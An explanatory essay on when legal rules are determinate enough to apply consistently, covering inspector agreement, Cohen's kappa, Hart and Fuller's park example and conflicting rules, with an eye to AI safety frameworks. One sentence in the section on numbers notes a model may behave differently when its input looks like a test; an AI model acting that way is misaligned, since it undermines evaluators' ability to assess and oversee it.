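# When rules are determinate enough to apply consistently, and whether AI safety standards can be

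## What a determinate rule is and how consistency is measured

A rule is determinate in a particular case when everyone who applies it correctly must reach the same result. Philosophers of law have long disputed how often legal rules are determinate. The question matters in practice because people cannot plan around a rule that officials apply differently to the same facts. It now also arises for the safety requirements that governments and companies write for AI.

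Two health inspectors looked at the same Caesar salad dressing, made with raw eggs, at a Seattle restaurant. One thought it called for a citation and the other did not. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program, described the case in the *Boston Review* in 2016. Both inspectors worked under the same health code, and nobody disputed the ingredients. The disagreement alone does not show whether one inspector misread the code or the code left the matter open.

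Such splits were common in the county. In a randomized trial, pairs of county inspectors visited restaurants together, scored violations separately and then compared notes. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017) reports that they disagreed 60% of the time while observing identical conditions.

When inspectors apply a rule differently, a restaurant owner who does not know which one will come cannot know how to handle eggs, and so lacks fair notice of what the law requires. Inconsistency also means unequal treatment, sometimes in far more serious matters. Ho notes that among New York immigration judges who had heard more than a hundred asylum cases, one granted 6% of claims and another 91%, although the office assigns cases without regard to their merits. Inconsistency also raises a worry about officials' power, because a supervisor or court has little ground to correct an official who may lawfully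 choose either result. Inspectors' managers give similar reasons for consistency. In *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, a talk to food and drug officials, Elias (2017) listed fairness between facilities and letting establishments know what to expect.

### How much a rule leaves open

The standard vocabulary for determinacy comes from the legal theorist Lawrence Solum. His paper *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) responds to critical legal studies, a movement of American scholars, many of whom held that a competent judge can justify a decision for either side in any lawsuit. Solum compared the set of all orders a judge could conceivably issue, however ridiculous, with the set of results that the legal materials allow.

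- The law is determinate in a case if the set of allowed results has exactly one member.
- It is underdeterminate if the allowed set is smaller than the set of imaginable results. (Read to the letter, this would take in determinate cases too, so the word is useful only where more than one result remains.)
- It is indeterminate if the two sets are identical, so that the law excludes nothing.

The Seattle code is determinate in the dressing case if it allows only a citation. It is underdeterminate if it allows either a citation or a spoken warning, but not closing the restaurant for a year. It would be indeterminate only if the inspector could do anything at all, and Solum thinks that rules exclude some outcomes even in the hardest real cases. One critic had argued that even the constitutional rule requiring a president to be at least 35 is indeterminate, since a court might read it as a demand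 for maturity and admit a precocious 34-year-old. Solum replied that the rule, read that way, would still exclude an immature eleven-year-old, so it would still be a constraint, though a weaker one than people had supposed.

Easy cases illustrate the same point more simply. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), Solum's later summary for law students, describes a man who spends an afternoon at a Californian beach, reading and talking politics with friends. No prosecutor could show that he had monopolized a trade in breach of the Sherman Antitrust Act. A skeptic can add a conspiratorial conversation about prices, but by needing to add it, the skeptic concedes that the original case had only one correct answer.

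Solum's argument defeats the claim that the law permits any result. It does much less to show that officials will apply the law consistently, because two officials can still disagree when the law permits only two results. *Determinacy, Objectivity, and Authority* (1993), by the legal philosophers Coleman and Leiter, therefore works with a more modest version of the critics' thesis, that legal reasons never single out one result in important or hard cases. It accepts that the law is indeterminate in a range of such cases. The width of that range is difficult to judge from court reports because, as the Legal Theory Lexicon points out, parties tend to settle when the law is clear. The disputes that reach a judge therefore overstate how often a rule leaves people in doubt.

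Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively concludes that vagueness, silence and contradiction never leave a judge without a legal answer. On that view, the Seattle code did settle the matter of the eggs, and one inspector missed the answer. Even so, a correct answer will not make officials agree if competent people cannot reliably find it.

The room for disagreement also varies between areas of law, and Surden (2011) argues in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that it makes little sense to ask how determinate law is overall. A driver who stays below the posted limit can be fairly sure of complying with the speeding laws. Tax software applies a coded version of the American income tax rules to the facts a taxpayer enters, and the Internal Revenue Service routinely accepts the result, but people don't expect software to resolve most free speech disputes this way.

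Surden explains how determinate an area of law is by the choices open to an official, such as which laws govern the case and how to apply them. Each open choice adds uncertainty. An area of law becomes determinate when explicit rules, narrow wording or officials' habits of restraint close off those choices. For example, tax officials could in principle keep challenging the fixed body of provisions that tax software encodes, and taxpayers can rely on those provisions partly because officials hold back.

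### Rules and standards

Lawyers also divide norms into rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow, defines the difference by whether lawmakers fix a norm's content before people act or leave an adjudicator to fix it afterwards. "Do not exceed 70 mph" is a rule, because the driver and the police officer can both know its content in advance. "Drive prudently" is a standard, because someone has to work out after the drive what prudence required on that road in that weather. Kaplow treated the choice between them as largely a matter of cost, which depends on how often people will apply the norm.

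The division between rules and standards does not match Solum's exactly. A speed limit for "motor vehicles" is a rule, but it may be unclear whether it covers an electric scooter. The standard "drive prudently" clearly forbids driving blindfolded. With a rule, most of the argument happens earlier, during drafting, when the drafters can settle many cases at once.

Health codes contain both rules and standards. Ho cites the requirement of "adequate spacing" between foods, meant to prevent cross-contamination, as one of the vague terms that give inspectors discretion. Replacing this standard with a minimum distance in inches would make it a rule. Inspectors would agree more often, but the rule would be over-inclusive, because it would prohibit placing sealed jars close together even when this is harmless, and under-inclusive, because it would allow raw chicken that drips from a shelf at the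 approved distance.

### Agreement, prediction and accuracy

Surden uses "determinacy" as a synonym for constrained predictability. Coleman and Leiter distinguish determinacy from predictability, and their usage is safer for studying consistency. They call an outcome determinate if legal reasons support it and no other, and predictable if someone can forecast it on any basis. Lawyers forecast decisions fairly well from an informal knowledge of judges' psychology, politics and culture, even where the legal reasons would support more than one outcome. Surden mentions a study in which experts on constitutional law predicted Supreme Court decisions correctly 59% of the time, while a statistical model that used no legal argument was correct 75% of the time.

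Officials can agree for bad reasons. Suppose every inspector in an office distrusts food carts and cites them whatever their condition. The inspectors' reports will match and a cart owner can predict them, though nothing in the health code requires the citations. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a rule is determinate until someone has ruled out a shared prejudice or habit. Low agreement doesn't prove that a rule is indeterminate either, because some of the officials may be making mistakes.

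Coleman and Leiter also weaken part of the case for determinacy. Fair notice, they argue, requires only that people can predict what officials will do. Using force against a losing party requires more, because legal reasons must support the decision, but those reasons may support other decisions too. This seems right for a single litigant. But if two restaurants have the same dressing and only one receives a citation, each decision might be defensible on its own, and the cited owner would still have a complaint about unequal treatment.

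In measurement research, reliability is the extent to which different people reach the same result on the same facts, and validity is the extent to which the result tracks what it is meant to track. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. If a ruler marked as 12 inches long is really 13 inches long, ten people who use it to measure a 39-inch table will all get the same wrong answer, 36 inches. Validity without reliability is harder to achieve, because if two inspectors give opposite verdicts on whether a dressing breaks the code, at most one of them can be right.

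Food inspectors could agree closely with one another about violations that have little to do with whether diners fall ill. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias 2019) describes mixed evidence on whether inspection scores correlate with outbreaks of foodborne illness. Ho and Elias's evaluation of King County's restaurant ratings found no appreciable effect on illness eighteen months into the rollout, but this is indirect evidence about the ratings' accuracy, since an accurate rating may not change where people eat.

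### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. Its weakness is that people also agree by chance. Bland gives an artificial example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, an extract from a medical statistics textbook. One observer answers "no" in 80 cases out of 100, and another answers "no" every time. They agree in 80% of cases, although the second observer's answers carry no information about the cases.

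Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the proportion of cases in which the two observers agree, and pₑ is the proportion in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, as with Bland's two observers.

If two inspectors check the same 100 restaurants against one requirement and agree in 90 cases, kappa depends on how often they mark the requirement "met" rather than "not met". If each marks "met" 90% of the time, they would both mark "met" by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and both mark "not met" by chance in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each marks "met" half the time, chance agreement falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa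 rises to 0.80.

| | Each marks "met" 90% of the time | Each marks "met" 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "met" | 85 | 45 |
| Both mark "not met" | 5 | 45 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The difference comes from the restaurants where at least one inspector found a violation. In the left-hand column there were 15 of these, and both inspectors found a violation in only 5. In the right-hand column both did in 45 out of 55. Bland reproduces a common guide that labels a kappa of 0.44 "moderate" and one of 0.80 "good", but he warns that what counts as good depends on how people will use the assessment.

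Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, by falling when violations are rare even though the observers are just as accurate. In Bland's model, each observer has the same probability of being right whatever the true answer is. If that probability is 95%, two observers agree in about 90% of cases. Kappa is then 0.81 if half the restaurants are in violation, 0.61 if one in ten is, and 0.25 if one in fifty is. Xie (2013) objects to the usual verbal labels for kappa because it varies dramatically at the same rate of agreement. The full table of counts is more useful than either percent agreement or kappa. Serious violations are often rare, so for safety rules a high percent agreement may mean very little and a low kappa may understate the accuracy of careful inspectors.

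Measured consistency also depends on what counts as a case. The 60% from King County is, according to Ho and Elias, the share of inspections in which the pair cited major code items differently, not the share of individual items on which they disagreed. If two inspectors checked ten items and agreed on each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, they would still disagree on at least one item in about 61% of inspections.

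### AI safety standards and five conditions for consistency

In the phrase "AI safety standard", the word "standard" has its everyday sense of a requirement, which may be a rule or a standard in Kaplow's terms. Many of these requirements appear in safety frameworks, which developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish to explain how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. Frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe a level of ability, such as giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Developers look for that ability through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or will do. The results depend partly on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and further training. Two competent teams could test the same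 model and disagree about whether it gives "serious help", much as the inspectors disagreed about the eggs. Some laws instead use a compute threshold, which is a set amount of computation used to train a model. This leaves less to judgment but measures danger only indirectly.

Five conditions affect whether people applying any of these kinds of norm will reach the same result. The list combines work from legal theory and studies of regulation, and no single author proposes it.

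1. **Context.** The less a rule's meaning depends on the setting in which someone reads it, the fewer readings its interpreters have to choose between.
2. **Conflict.** Two rules that are each perfectly clear can still leave a case open if they support opposite results and nothing ranks one above the other.
3. **Shared concepts.** Inspectors need roughly the same idea of "adequate" before they can agree that the spacing between foods is adequate.
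4. **Simplicity.** Officials can check the speed of a car more uniformly than a complicated activity such as the care of nursing-home residents, where Ho cites a study that traced unreliable inspections to the complexity of the regulations.
5. **Settlement.** Someone with authority can decide a question on which front-line officials differ, as New York's health department did when it overruled an inspector who had cited a cocktail bar over its raw egg whites.

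## How context affects what a rule means

Rules consist mostly of ordinary words, and what an ordinary word covers can vary with context. Legal philosophers have argued since 1958 about how much doubt this creates, mostly using one invented rule, "No vehicles in the park."

### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, introduced the example in the *Harvard Law Review*. The word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning that includes an ordinary car. A park keeper can turn the car away without asking what the rule is for or whether it is a good rule, so the rule is determinate for the car. Hart granted that the word does not settle whether bicycles, roller skates or toy cars may enter, and he called such cases the word's penumbra.

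Lon Fuller of Harvard replied that purpose matters even in the core, so whether the rule forbids an ordinary car also depends on what the rule is for. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park, and residents who find the memorial ugly invoke the rule against it. The truck is as plainly a vehicle as any car, yet Fuller thought it obvious that the rule does not forbid the memorial. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) explains the reasoning with a likely purpose, keeping visitors safe, which a moving car would defeat but a truck on a pedestal would not.

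If Fuller is right, officials can apply a rule consistently only if they agree about its purpose, and a rule's purpose can be as uncertain as its words. Safety, quiet, clean air and a pleasant view are all plausible reasons to keep vehicles out of a park, and the residents who dislike the truck could appeal to the view. Schauer points out in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that purposes also have further purposes behind them. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, and that aim serves a deeper one. An official who always looks to the next purpose ends up weighing every consideration in each case.

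Schauer treats a rule as a generalization about what usually serves its purpose, so it will be over-inclusive in some cases and under-inclusive in others. "No dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant and lets in a bear. An official who departs from the rule in every such case is using it as a rule of thumb, which is not itself a reason for any decision. For Schauer, an official decides by rule only when the words count as a reason even where the purpose favors the opposite result. On this view, the words do cover Fuller's truck, even though it is a memorial. Keeping it out may be a bad result, but having a rule means accepting bad results in some cases.

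There are practical reasons to follow a rule's words even when doing so sometimes leads to a worse outcome. Struchiner and colleagues summarize an argument from Schauer's other work that following the words takes less time and fewer resources than seeking the best outcome each time. It may also produce fewer mistakes overall, because the best outcome is often hard to identify. People who disagree about what is good can still plan around a text they all understand.

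These arguments do not show that officials should always follow a rule's words. Schauer thinks American officials give rules presumptive force, meaning they depart from a rule only for strong reasons. Gavison, in *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules* (1991), accepts this description but finds it has little practical "bite". Two officials may both presume the words bind and still disagree about whether a war memorial is a strong enough reason to depart from them.

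A word's core can also become less secure over time. Open texture is the possibility that a general term leaves unforeseen cases undecided. A council that banned vehicles in 1958 could have written a clause about bicycles, but it could hardly have foreseen delivery robots. Careful drafting therefore shrinks the penumbra but does not remove open texture. Schauer adds that a rule may fit its purpose perfectly when lawmakers write it and still fit badly in circumstances nobody imagined.

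### Whether past applications fix the next one

Hart and Schauer assume that a word has some settled applications. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical doubt from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Arulanantham's *Breaking the Rules?* (1998) traces the argument from arithmetic into law.

Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A skeptic objects that this breaks with their own past use of "plus", by which they really meant a different function, "quus":

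x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

On that reading the answer should be 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, so their past answers can't show that they meant addition. They might reply that adding means counting two groups together, but the skeptic can give "counting" an equally strange reading. Each rule offered to explain the previous one needs an explanation in turn. The person may always have been disposed to say 125, but that shows only what they would answer, not whether the answer is right. The skeptic concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can know what they meant.

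The same doubt applies to words. A park keeper's past decisions fit a rule that bans vehicles, but they fit equally well a rule that bans them only until next Tuesday. In the 1980s the legal scholars James Boyle, Mark Tushnet and Charles Yablon used arguments of this kind to challenge the idea that legal rules determine judges' decisions. If nothing fixes the next correct use of a word, and legal rules consist of words, then no legal rule can compel a judge to reach one result. Decisions may still be predictable, but the judges' ideology or training must explain why. Arulanantham reads this mainly as an attack on the legitimacy of courts, since citizens can vote to change a statute but have no such control over a judge's ideology.

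Brian Langille, Gene Smith and Andrei Marmor replied that this use of Wittgenstein rests on Kripke's misreading of him. The regress starts only if following a rule always requires interpreting it first. Wittgenstein held that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do. Children learn to add, and to use the word "car", through examples and correction, until they do it as everyone else does. This shared practice settles how the rules apply in ordinary cases, so no further formula is needed.

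Gavison replies more bluntly that the radical doubt applies to games, mathematics, logic and everyday language as much as to law. Scholars who really believed it would have to stop teaching legal doctrine and writing articles that they expect others to understand. Because the doubt applies equally to every rule, it also cannot explain why people apply some rules more consistently than others. For example, people who agree about 68 + 57 disagree about whether a salad dressing breaks a health code.

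The appeal to practice works less well for hard legal cases. If people have no settled way of treating delivery robots, a judge has no practice to consult. Arulanantham accepts the appeal for simple sums and everyday speech but doubts that it can justify contested court decisions. Judges and lawyers are a small group with shared habits of interpretation, and their decisions bind people who had no part in forming those habits. Their agreement with one another is not a reason for the losing party to accept the result.

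A shared practice may also use criteria that the rule does not contain. *Using Legal Rules in an Indeterminate World* (Gregg, 1999) describes the sociologist David Sudnow's 1965 research on how public defenders arranged guilty pleas. Defenders often agreed to reduce burglary to a lesser charge. The penal code had no rule for these reductions, and defenders relied instead on their own picture of a typical burglary. That picture included the neighborhood, the defendant's race and class, and the manner of the offense, none of which was relevant to the code's definition.

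Gregg concludes that scholars should ask whether officials use indeterminate rules competently, since no standard of correctness holds across cases. That conclusion may be unwarranted even for the burglaries, because a critic can use the code's own definition to object to what the defenders did. Gregg also accepts that only a small proportion of legal rules are deeply problematic in this way.

### Experiments on text and purpose

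Hart and Fuller's dispute is partly about how people actually apply rules, which Struchiner and colleagues tested with 272 volunteers. They told the volunteers about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around barking. The owner said the ban was meant to spare customers a nuisance. Each volunteer judged four of eight incidents and rated, from 1 to 7, how clearly a dog was involved and how clearly it bothered other customers. The table shows seven of the eight incidents.

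| Incident | Said the rule was broken | Was a dog (average) | Bothered customers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Stuffed dead dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The rule's words influenced volunteers more than its purpose did, since far more of them objected to a harmless dog than to an annoying robot. They split almost evenly on the guide dog, although they were surer that it was a dog than they were about any other case and thought it about as harmless as the quiet dog. Their doubt therefore came neither from the word "dog" nor from the owner's stated purpose. Many of them probably knew that restaurants usually admit guide dogs and assumed an exception that the owner had not written.

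In a second experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including the one about vehicles in the park. When an act broke only the words of a rule, 62% called it a violation, but only 22% did when an act defeated only the purpose. This favors Hart over Fuller as a description of how people judge, but the preference for text depended on how the researchers asked the question. In a later experiment with 364 people, it appeared only when participants also had to say whether the person was morally blameworthy. With that question included, agreement that the person broke the rule was 4.6 on a seven-point scale for breaches of the words alone and 3.5 for breaches of the purpose alone. Without it, both scored about 3.5. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that a separate question about blame led people to treat rule-breaking as distinct from blame. If so, the layout of an inspection form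 might also change how literally inspectors read a code.

Time for reflection also affects how people apply a rule. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), gave 359 online workers short cases under eight rules, such as a ban on shoes in an apartment. One group had to answer within four seconds, and the other had to wait fifteen seconds and explain each answer in writing. The first two columns of figures below show the share who said the person broke the rule. The other two show how often two participants picked at random would give the same answer, which is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share who said yes.

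| What the act went against | Yes, after a delay | Yes, under time pressure | Two people agree, after a delay | Two people agree, under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and purpose | 96% | 94% | 92% | 89% |
| Words only | 67% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| Purpose only | 26% | 43% | 62% | 51% |
| Neither | 6% | 7% | 89% | 87% |

Participants agreed about nine times in ten when a rule's words and purpose supported the same answer. When the two conflicted and time was short, they agreed about half the time, as they would if they had answered at random. These figures combine eight rules, so agreement on any one case may have been somewhat higher. Reflection increased agreement, mainly because more participants followed the text, but much disagreement remained.

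Flanagan and colleagues also found that people's apparent attention to a rule's purpose is partly moral judgment. They gave 127 law students in Ireland rules with either a decent or a wicked purpose. In one case, a king set a speed limit either to make roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The students rated an act as more of a violation when it defeated a decent purpose, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but defeating a wicked purpose made no reliable difference. Two officials may therefore agree about what a lawmaker wanted and still apply the rule differently because they disagree about whether that purpose was good.

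People do not always favor a rule's text over its purpose, even with time to think. Another of these experiments, with 404 participants, used rules whose purposes were either easy or hard to guess. For example, a ban on phones in class served either to keep pupils' attention (easy) or to reduce envy of expensive accessories (hard). When the purpose was hard to guess, breaches of the words scored 3.3 on a four-point scale and breaches of the purpose scored 2.6. When it was easy to guess, breaches of the words scored 2.6 and breaches of the purpose scored 2.8.

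People read rules more literally when they want their answers to match other people's. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in fifteen countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the cases, a law that punishes drivers if a breathalyzer detects any alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol violates the text but not the purpose, which is to avoid accidents, while one who has taken ecstasy violates the purpose but not the text. People generally gave more weight to the text, though how much more varied between countries, and legal experts favored it more than laypeople did. In a separate two-player game, participants who had an incentive to coordinate but could not communicate kept closer to the literal meaning.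 Hannikainen's explanation is that people with different moral views can all identify the literal meaning, which makes it an obvious point to agree on.

This supports Schauer's case for binding words, at least where the words are clear. *Standard Textualism*, a law article, argues that judges who read statutes by ordinary language produce standards more than rules, because ordinary language is imprecise in the way standards are. Telling inspectors to follow the literal meaning of "adequate spacing" would not make them agree much more.

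### Numbers, lists, definitions and exceptions

Drafters can write rules that rely less on the reader to fill in context. The usual drafting techniques settle some cases, but they shift the remaining doubt to the meaning of another word.

A rule that sets a clear number can still be unclear about what the number applies to. Irish law requires an applicant for citizenship to have completed "one year's continuous residence" just before applying. As Flanagan and colleagues recount, the High Court ruled in 2019 that an Australian applicant, Roderick Jones, did not qualify. It consulted the *Oxford English Dictionary* and took "continuous" to mean unbroken, so that even a day trip abroad would disqualify an applicant. The Court of Appeal called this reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. Similarly, a compute threshold for AI models sets an amount, but people can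 still disagree about which computation counts. A pass mark on a safety evaluation sets a score, but that score may be a poor guide to ordinary use if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

**Closed lists.** The rule "No cars, trucks or motorcycles in the park" clearly allows bicycles, but it leaves doubt about whether a golf cart is a car. Schauer notes that open texture does not seem to affect closed sets, such as the Supreme Court justices who served before 1981. A list of kinds of vehicle is not closed in this way, because manufacturers keep making new things that may belong to one of those kinds. A list of license plates would be closed, but it would miss every vehicle registered later. An official applying a list must also decide how firmly to presume that lawmakers meant to leave out whatever they did not mention.

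A drafter could borrow a dictionary's definition of a vehicle as a "means of carrying or transporting something", but it would then be unclear what counts as "carrying". In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) imagines a reader in 2220 who relies on this definition and concludes that the vehicles of 2020 included roller skates, zip lines and baby carriers. People today generally judge that these are not vehicles.

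Tobia's experiments compared ordinary people's judgments with the results of consulting dictionaries and data on how often words occur together. Neither method reliably matched the judgments. Dictionary definitions tended to produce broad readings, while usage data favored typical examples, such as cars for "vehicle." Two officials who both want the ordinary meaning could therefore disagree about a bicycle because one consulted a dictionary and the other a database. A definition written for the rule avoids that choice. Defining a vehicle as "a machine with a motor that carries people" excludes roller skates, but leaves doubt about a car whose engine has been removed.

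**Stated exceptions.** "No vehicles except emergency vehicles" clearly allows an ambulance, but it leaves doubt about what counts as an emergency vehicle, since a doctor might drive a private car to reach a jogger who has collapsed. Stating an exception is most useful when only some people already assume it. If the restaurant owner had written "no dogs except guide dogs", the case that divided the volunteers almost evenly would have had a clear answer. People could still have disagreed about whether a dog in training is a "guide dog", but that question comes up less often.

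## How conflicts between rules leave cases open

Clear rules can still leave a case open when they conflict. Suppose a city's fire code requires restaurants to keep the kitchen's back door open while the ovens are on, and its health code requires outside doors to stay shut while food is uncovered. An inspector could check either rule at a glance, but a cook with the oven on and uncovered bread cannot obey both. One inspector might cite the cook for an open door and another for a shut one, and each would have applied a valid rule correctly.

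Coleman and Leiter distinguish this kind of conflict from a formal contradiction, in which the law contains both a statement and its denial. A contradiction would be much worse, because any conclusion follows from it. Suppose the law included both "the cook is liable" and "the cook is not liable." If the cook is liable, then either the cook or the mayor is liable. Since the cook is also not liable, the mayor must be. The same reasoning would make anyone else liable too, so the law would be indeterminate in Solum's sense. The two door rules only make the law underdeterminate, since they give no ground for fining the mayor.

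Coleman and Leiter think that legal standards rarely contradict each other formally, but they accept that valid rules sometimes support opposite results. Adding rules does not solve this problem, because a new rule may fill a gap but also apply to cases that an older rule already covers.

### Paired canons

The American legal realists, who studied how judges actually reach decisions, thought that legal materials usually support more than one result. The best-known demonstration is in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (1950) by Karl Llewellyn, a realist at Columbia University. He arranged the canons of construction, the maxims that courts use to interpret statutes, in 28 opposing pairs. Each pair has a "thrust" and a "parry", and he cited cases or treatises for both. The table paraphrases four of the pairs.

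| Thrust | Parry |
|---|---|
| A statute cannot go beyond its text. | A court may go beyond the text to achieve the statute's purpose. |
| Courts must give effect to plain language. | They need not if the literal reading is absurd or defeats the obvious purpose. |
| Every word must have some effect. | A court may ignore words that lawmakers inserted by mistake or that clash with the rest. |
| Mentioning one thing excludes others. | The things mentioned may only be examples. |

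If a park rule lists cars, trucks and motorcycles, a lawyer can use one rule of interpretation from the last pair to argue that quad bikes may enter, and an opponent can use the other to argue that they may not. Llewellyn found the same freedom in the use of precedent. He counted 26 ways of handling earlier decisions in the opinions that one state court issued on a single day, and he considered all of them correct. He concluded that a disputed question of law has several correct answers and that the court has to choose among them.

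Llewellyn did not think judges choose at random. He estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, the court sees what would make sense so clearly that lining up the authorities is almost automatic. A court's traditions and its judges' temperaments narrow the choice further.

Many of the pairs also conflict less than they appear to in the table, because the parry is an exception that applies only under certain conditions. Courts depart from plain language only when the literal reading is absurd or defeats the statute's purpose, so the second pair doesn't affect most speeding cases. That pair matters when people disagree about what is absurd. Capps adds that people face opposing clues in everyday conversation and usually work out what a speaker means within a fraction of a second. On this view, courts can weigh opposing canons in the same way. The comparison fits lawsuits less well, because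 a judge usually can't ask the legislature what it meant and each side pays a lawyer to find a favorable reading.

### The argument from contradiction

Critical legal scholars extended the argument from canons to the rules of law. Solum quotes an example from Duncan Kennedy, a leader of the movement. In contract law, a promise to take on extra obligations is unenforceable if the other side gives nothing in return. But a judge may find that the parties implicitly canceled their old contract and made a new one that includes them. Suppose a builder agrees to renovate a kitchen for $20,000, stops halfway and gets the owner to promise $25,000. The owner doesn't have to pay the additional $5,000 unless the judge finds that the two made a new contract. Following the realists, Kennedy thought that such rules hide the judge's real decision, which is whether one side coerced the other.

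Other members of the movement traced these conflicts to a "fundamental contradiction" in liberal society. People need one another but fear one another, and they want the state to protect their freedom although it can also take that freedom away. Clare Dalton concluded that opposing legal arguments have equal force and that doctrine cannot settle particular disputes.

Coleman and Leiter reply that needing people and fearing them is a tension, not a contradiction. Someone can lock the front door at night and still invite friends to dinner. Solum points out that disagreement about the reasons for a rule need not make its application uncertain. Economists can argue about whether a speed limit does more good than harm while drivers know exactly what the limit is.

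Solum mainly objects that examples of conflict, however numerous, do not show that every case contains one. To defend the strong claim, a critic would have to show that even an easy case, such as the afternoon at the beach, is open because of a deep conflict between the individual and other people. Dalton recognized the related difficulty that lawyers correctly predict many decisions. She considered whether shared cultural values supply the answers that doctrine does not. But if the culture contains the same contradictions, as she held, its values should be just as unable to settle cases.

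These replies refute the claim that conflict leaves every case open, but they do not resolve Kennedy's contract example. His 1976 article claimed only that any system of rules and exceptions contains some indeterminacy. How much indeterminacy remains depends largely on whether the legal system has a way to rank conflicting rules.

### Ranking one rule above another

Lawyers have four common devices for ordering rules, and each could settle the dispute about the kitchen door.

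- A higher law prevails over a lower one. If the fire code is state law and the health code is a city ordinance, the door stays open.
- A later law prevails over an earlier one of the same rank. If the city adopted the health code last, the door stays shut.
- A specific law prevails over a general one. If the fire code covers all buildings and the health code covers only kitchens, the door stays shut.
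- A listed exception prevails over the rule that contains it. If the health code requires shut doors "except while ovens are on", the door stays open.

Capps argues that such devices, which he calls priority rules, prevent almost all contradictions in American law. Officials still have to know which device applies. For example, the later of two conflicting federal statutes prevails, but when two panels of the same federal appeals court disagree, the earlier decision prevails.

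Courts can sometimes avoid ranking rules by reading them so that they no longer conflict. Capps considers two ordinances, one that bans "cats, dogs and other animals" from a museum and one that requires security guards there at night. Humans are animals, so the museum can't obey both if they are read literally. The conflict disappears if a court reads "other animals" as "other nonhuman animals", which is what any ordinary speaker would mean.

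The devices can also conflict with one another. In 1934 Congress gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and in 1972 it prohibited racial discrimination in most federal employment. The 1934 law was more specific, but the 1972 law was more recent. Non-Native employees challenged the preference, and a lower court held that the 1972 law had repealed it. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), holding that a specific statute prevails over a general one, whichever came first, unless Congress clearly intended otherwise.

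That decision ranked one device above another, but it left open when an intention is clear. If no priority rule resolved a contradiction, Capps would have the judge decide in light of the common good. Two judges could easily follow that instruction and reach different results. Listed exceptions leave less to argue about because the ranking is in the text, but the drafter has to foresee the conflict.

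### Principles and their weight

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1960s that law contains principles as well as rules. A principle has weight, so it can be outweighed in one case and still count in the next. Dworkin's best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a grandson who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the older man's will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave the grandson the property. The court denied it to him on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs.

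If principles are part of the law, a judge whose rules conflict or give no answer still has legal material to work with. Coleman and Leiter describe Dworkin as first holding that one of the litigants already has a right to win, so the case has a right answer. He imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who could find it. Coleman and Leiter read his later view as more relaxed, though he still thought that cases almost always have right answers.

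People may disagree about the weights, however. Two judges dissented in *Riggs* because they believed the court had to follow the statute. Coleman and Leiter raise the deeper problem that the values behind two principles may have no common scale. The law would then support more than one outcome, though they add that judges could still argue rationally about which to choose.

Capps is more optimistic about legal tests that list several factors without giving their weights. Capps argues that the judge should ask what the test is for, treat the listed factors as the only relevant ones, and weigh them by the best available theory of that purpose. Capps compares this to cutting two tablespoons from a stick of butter by eye, where a cook can aim for the right amount without hitting it exactly. But cooks who disagree about the amount can measure the butter, while judges have no equivalent way to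 settle a disagreement about weights.

### Counting possible conflicts

Long codes have more room for conflict than short ones. In a code of n norms, each norm can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

An Australian code for nursing homes has about 31 norms, and an American one has about 1,000. A code of 31 norms has 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs that could conflict, and a code of 1,000 has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500. The longer code has about 32 times as many norms but more than 1,000 times as many pairs. If one pair in 10,000 conflicted, the shorter code would probably contain no conflicts and the longer one about fifty.

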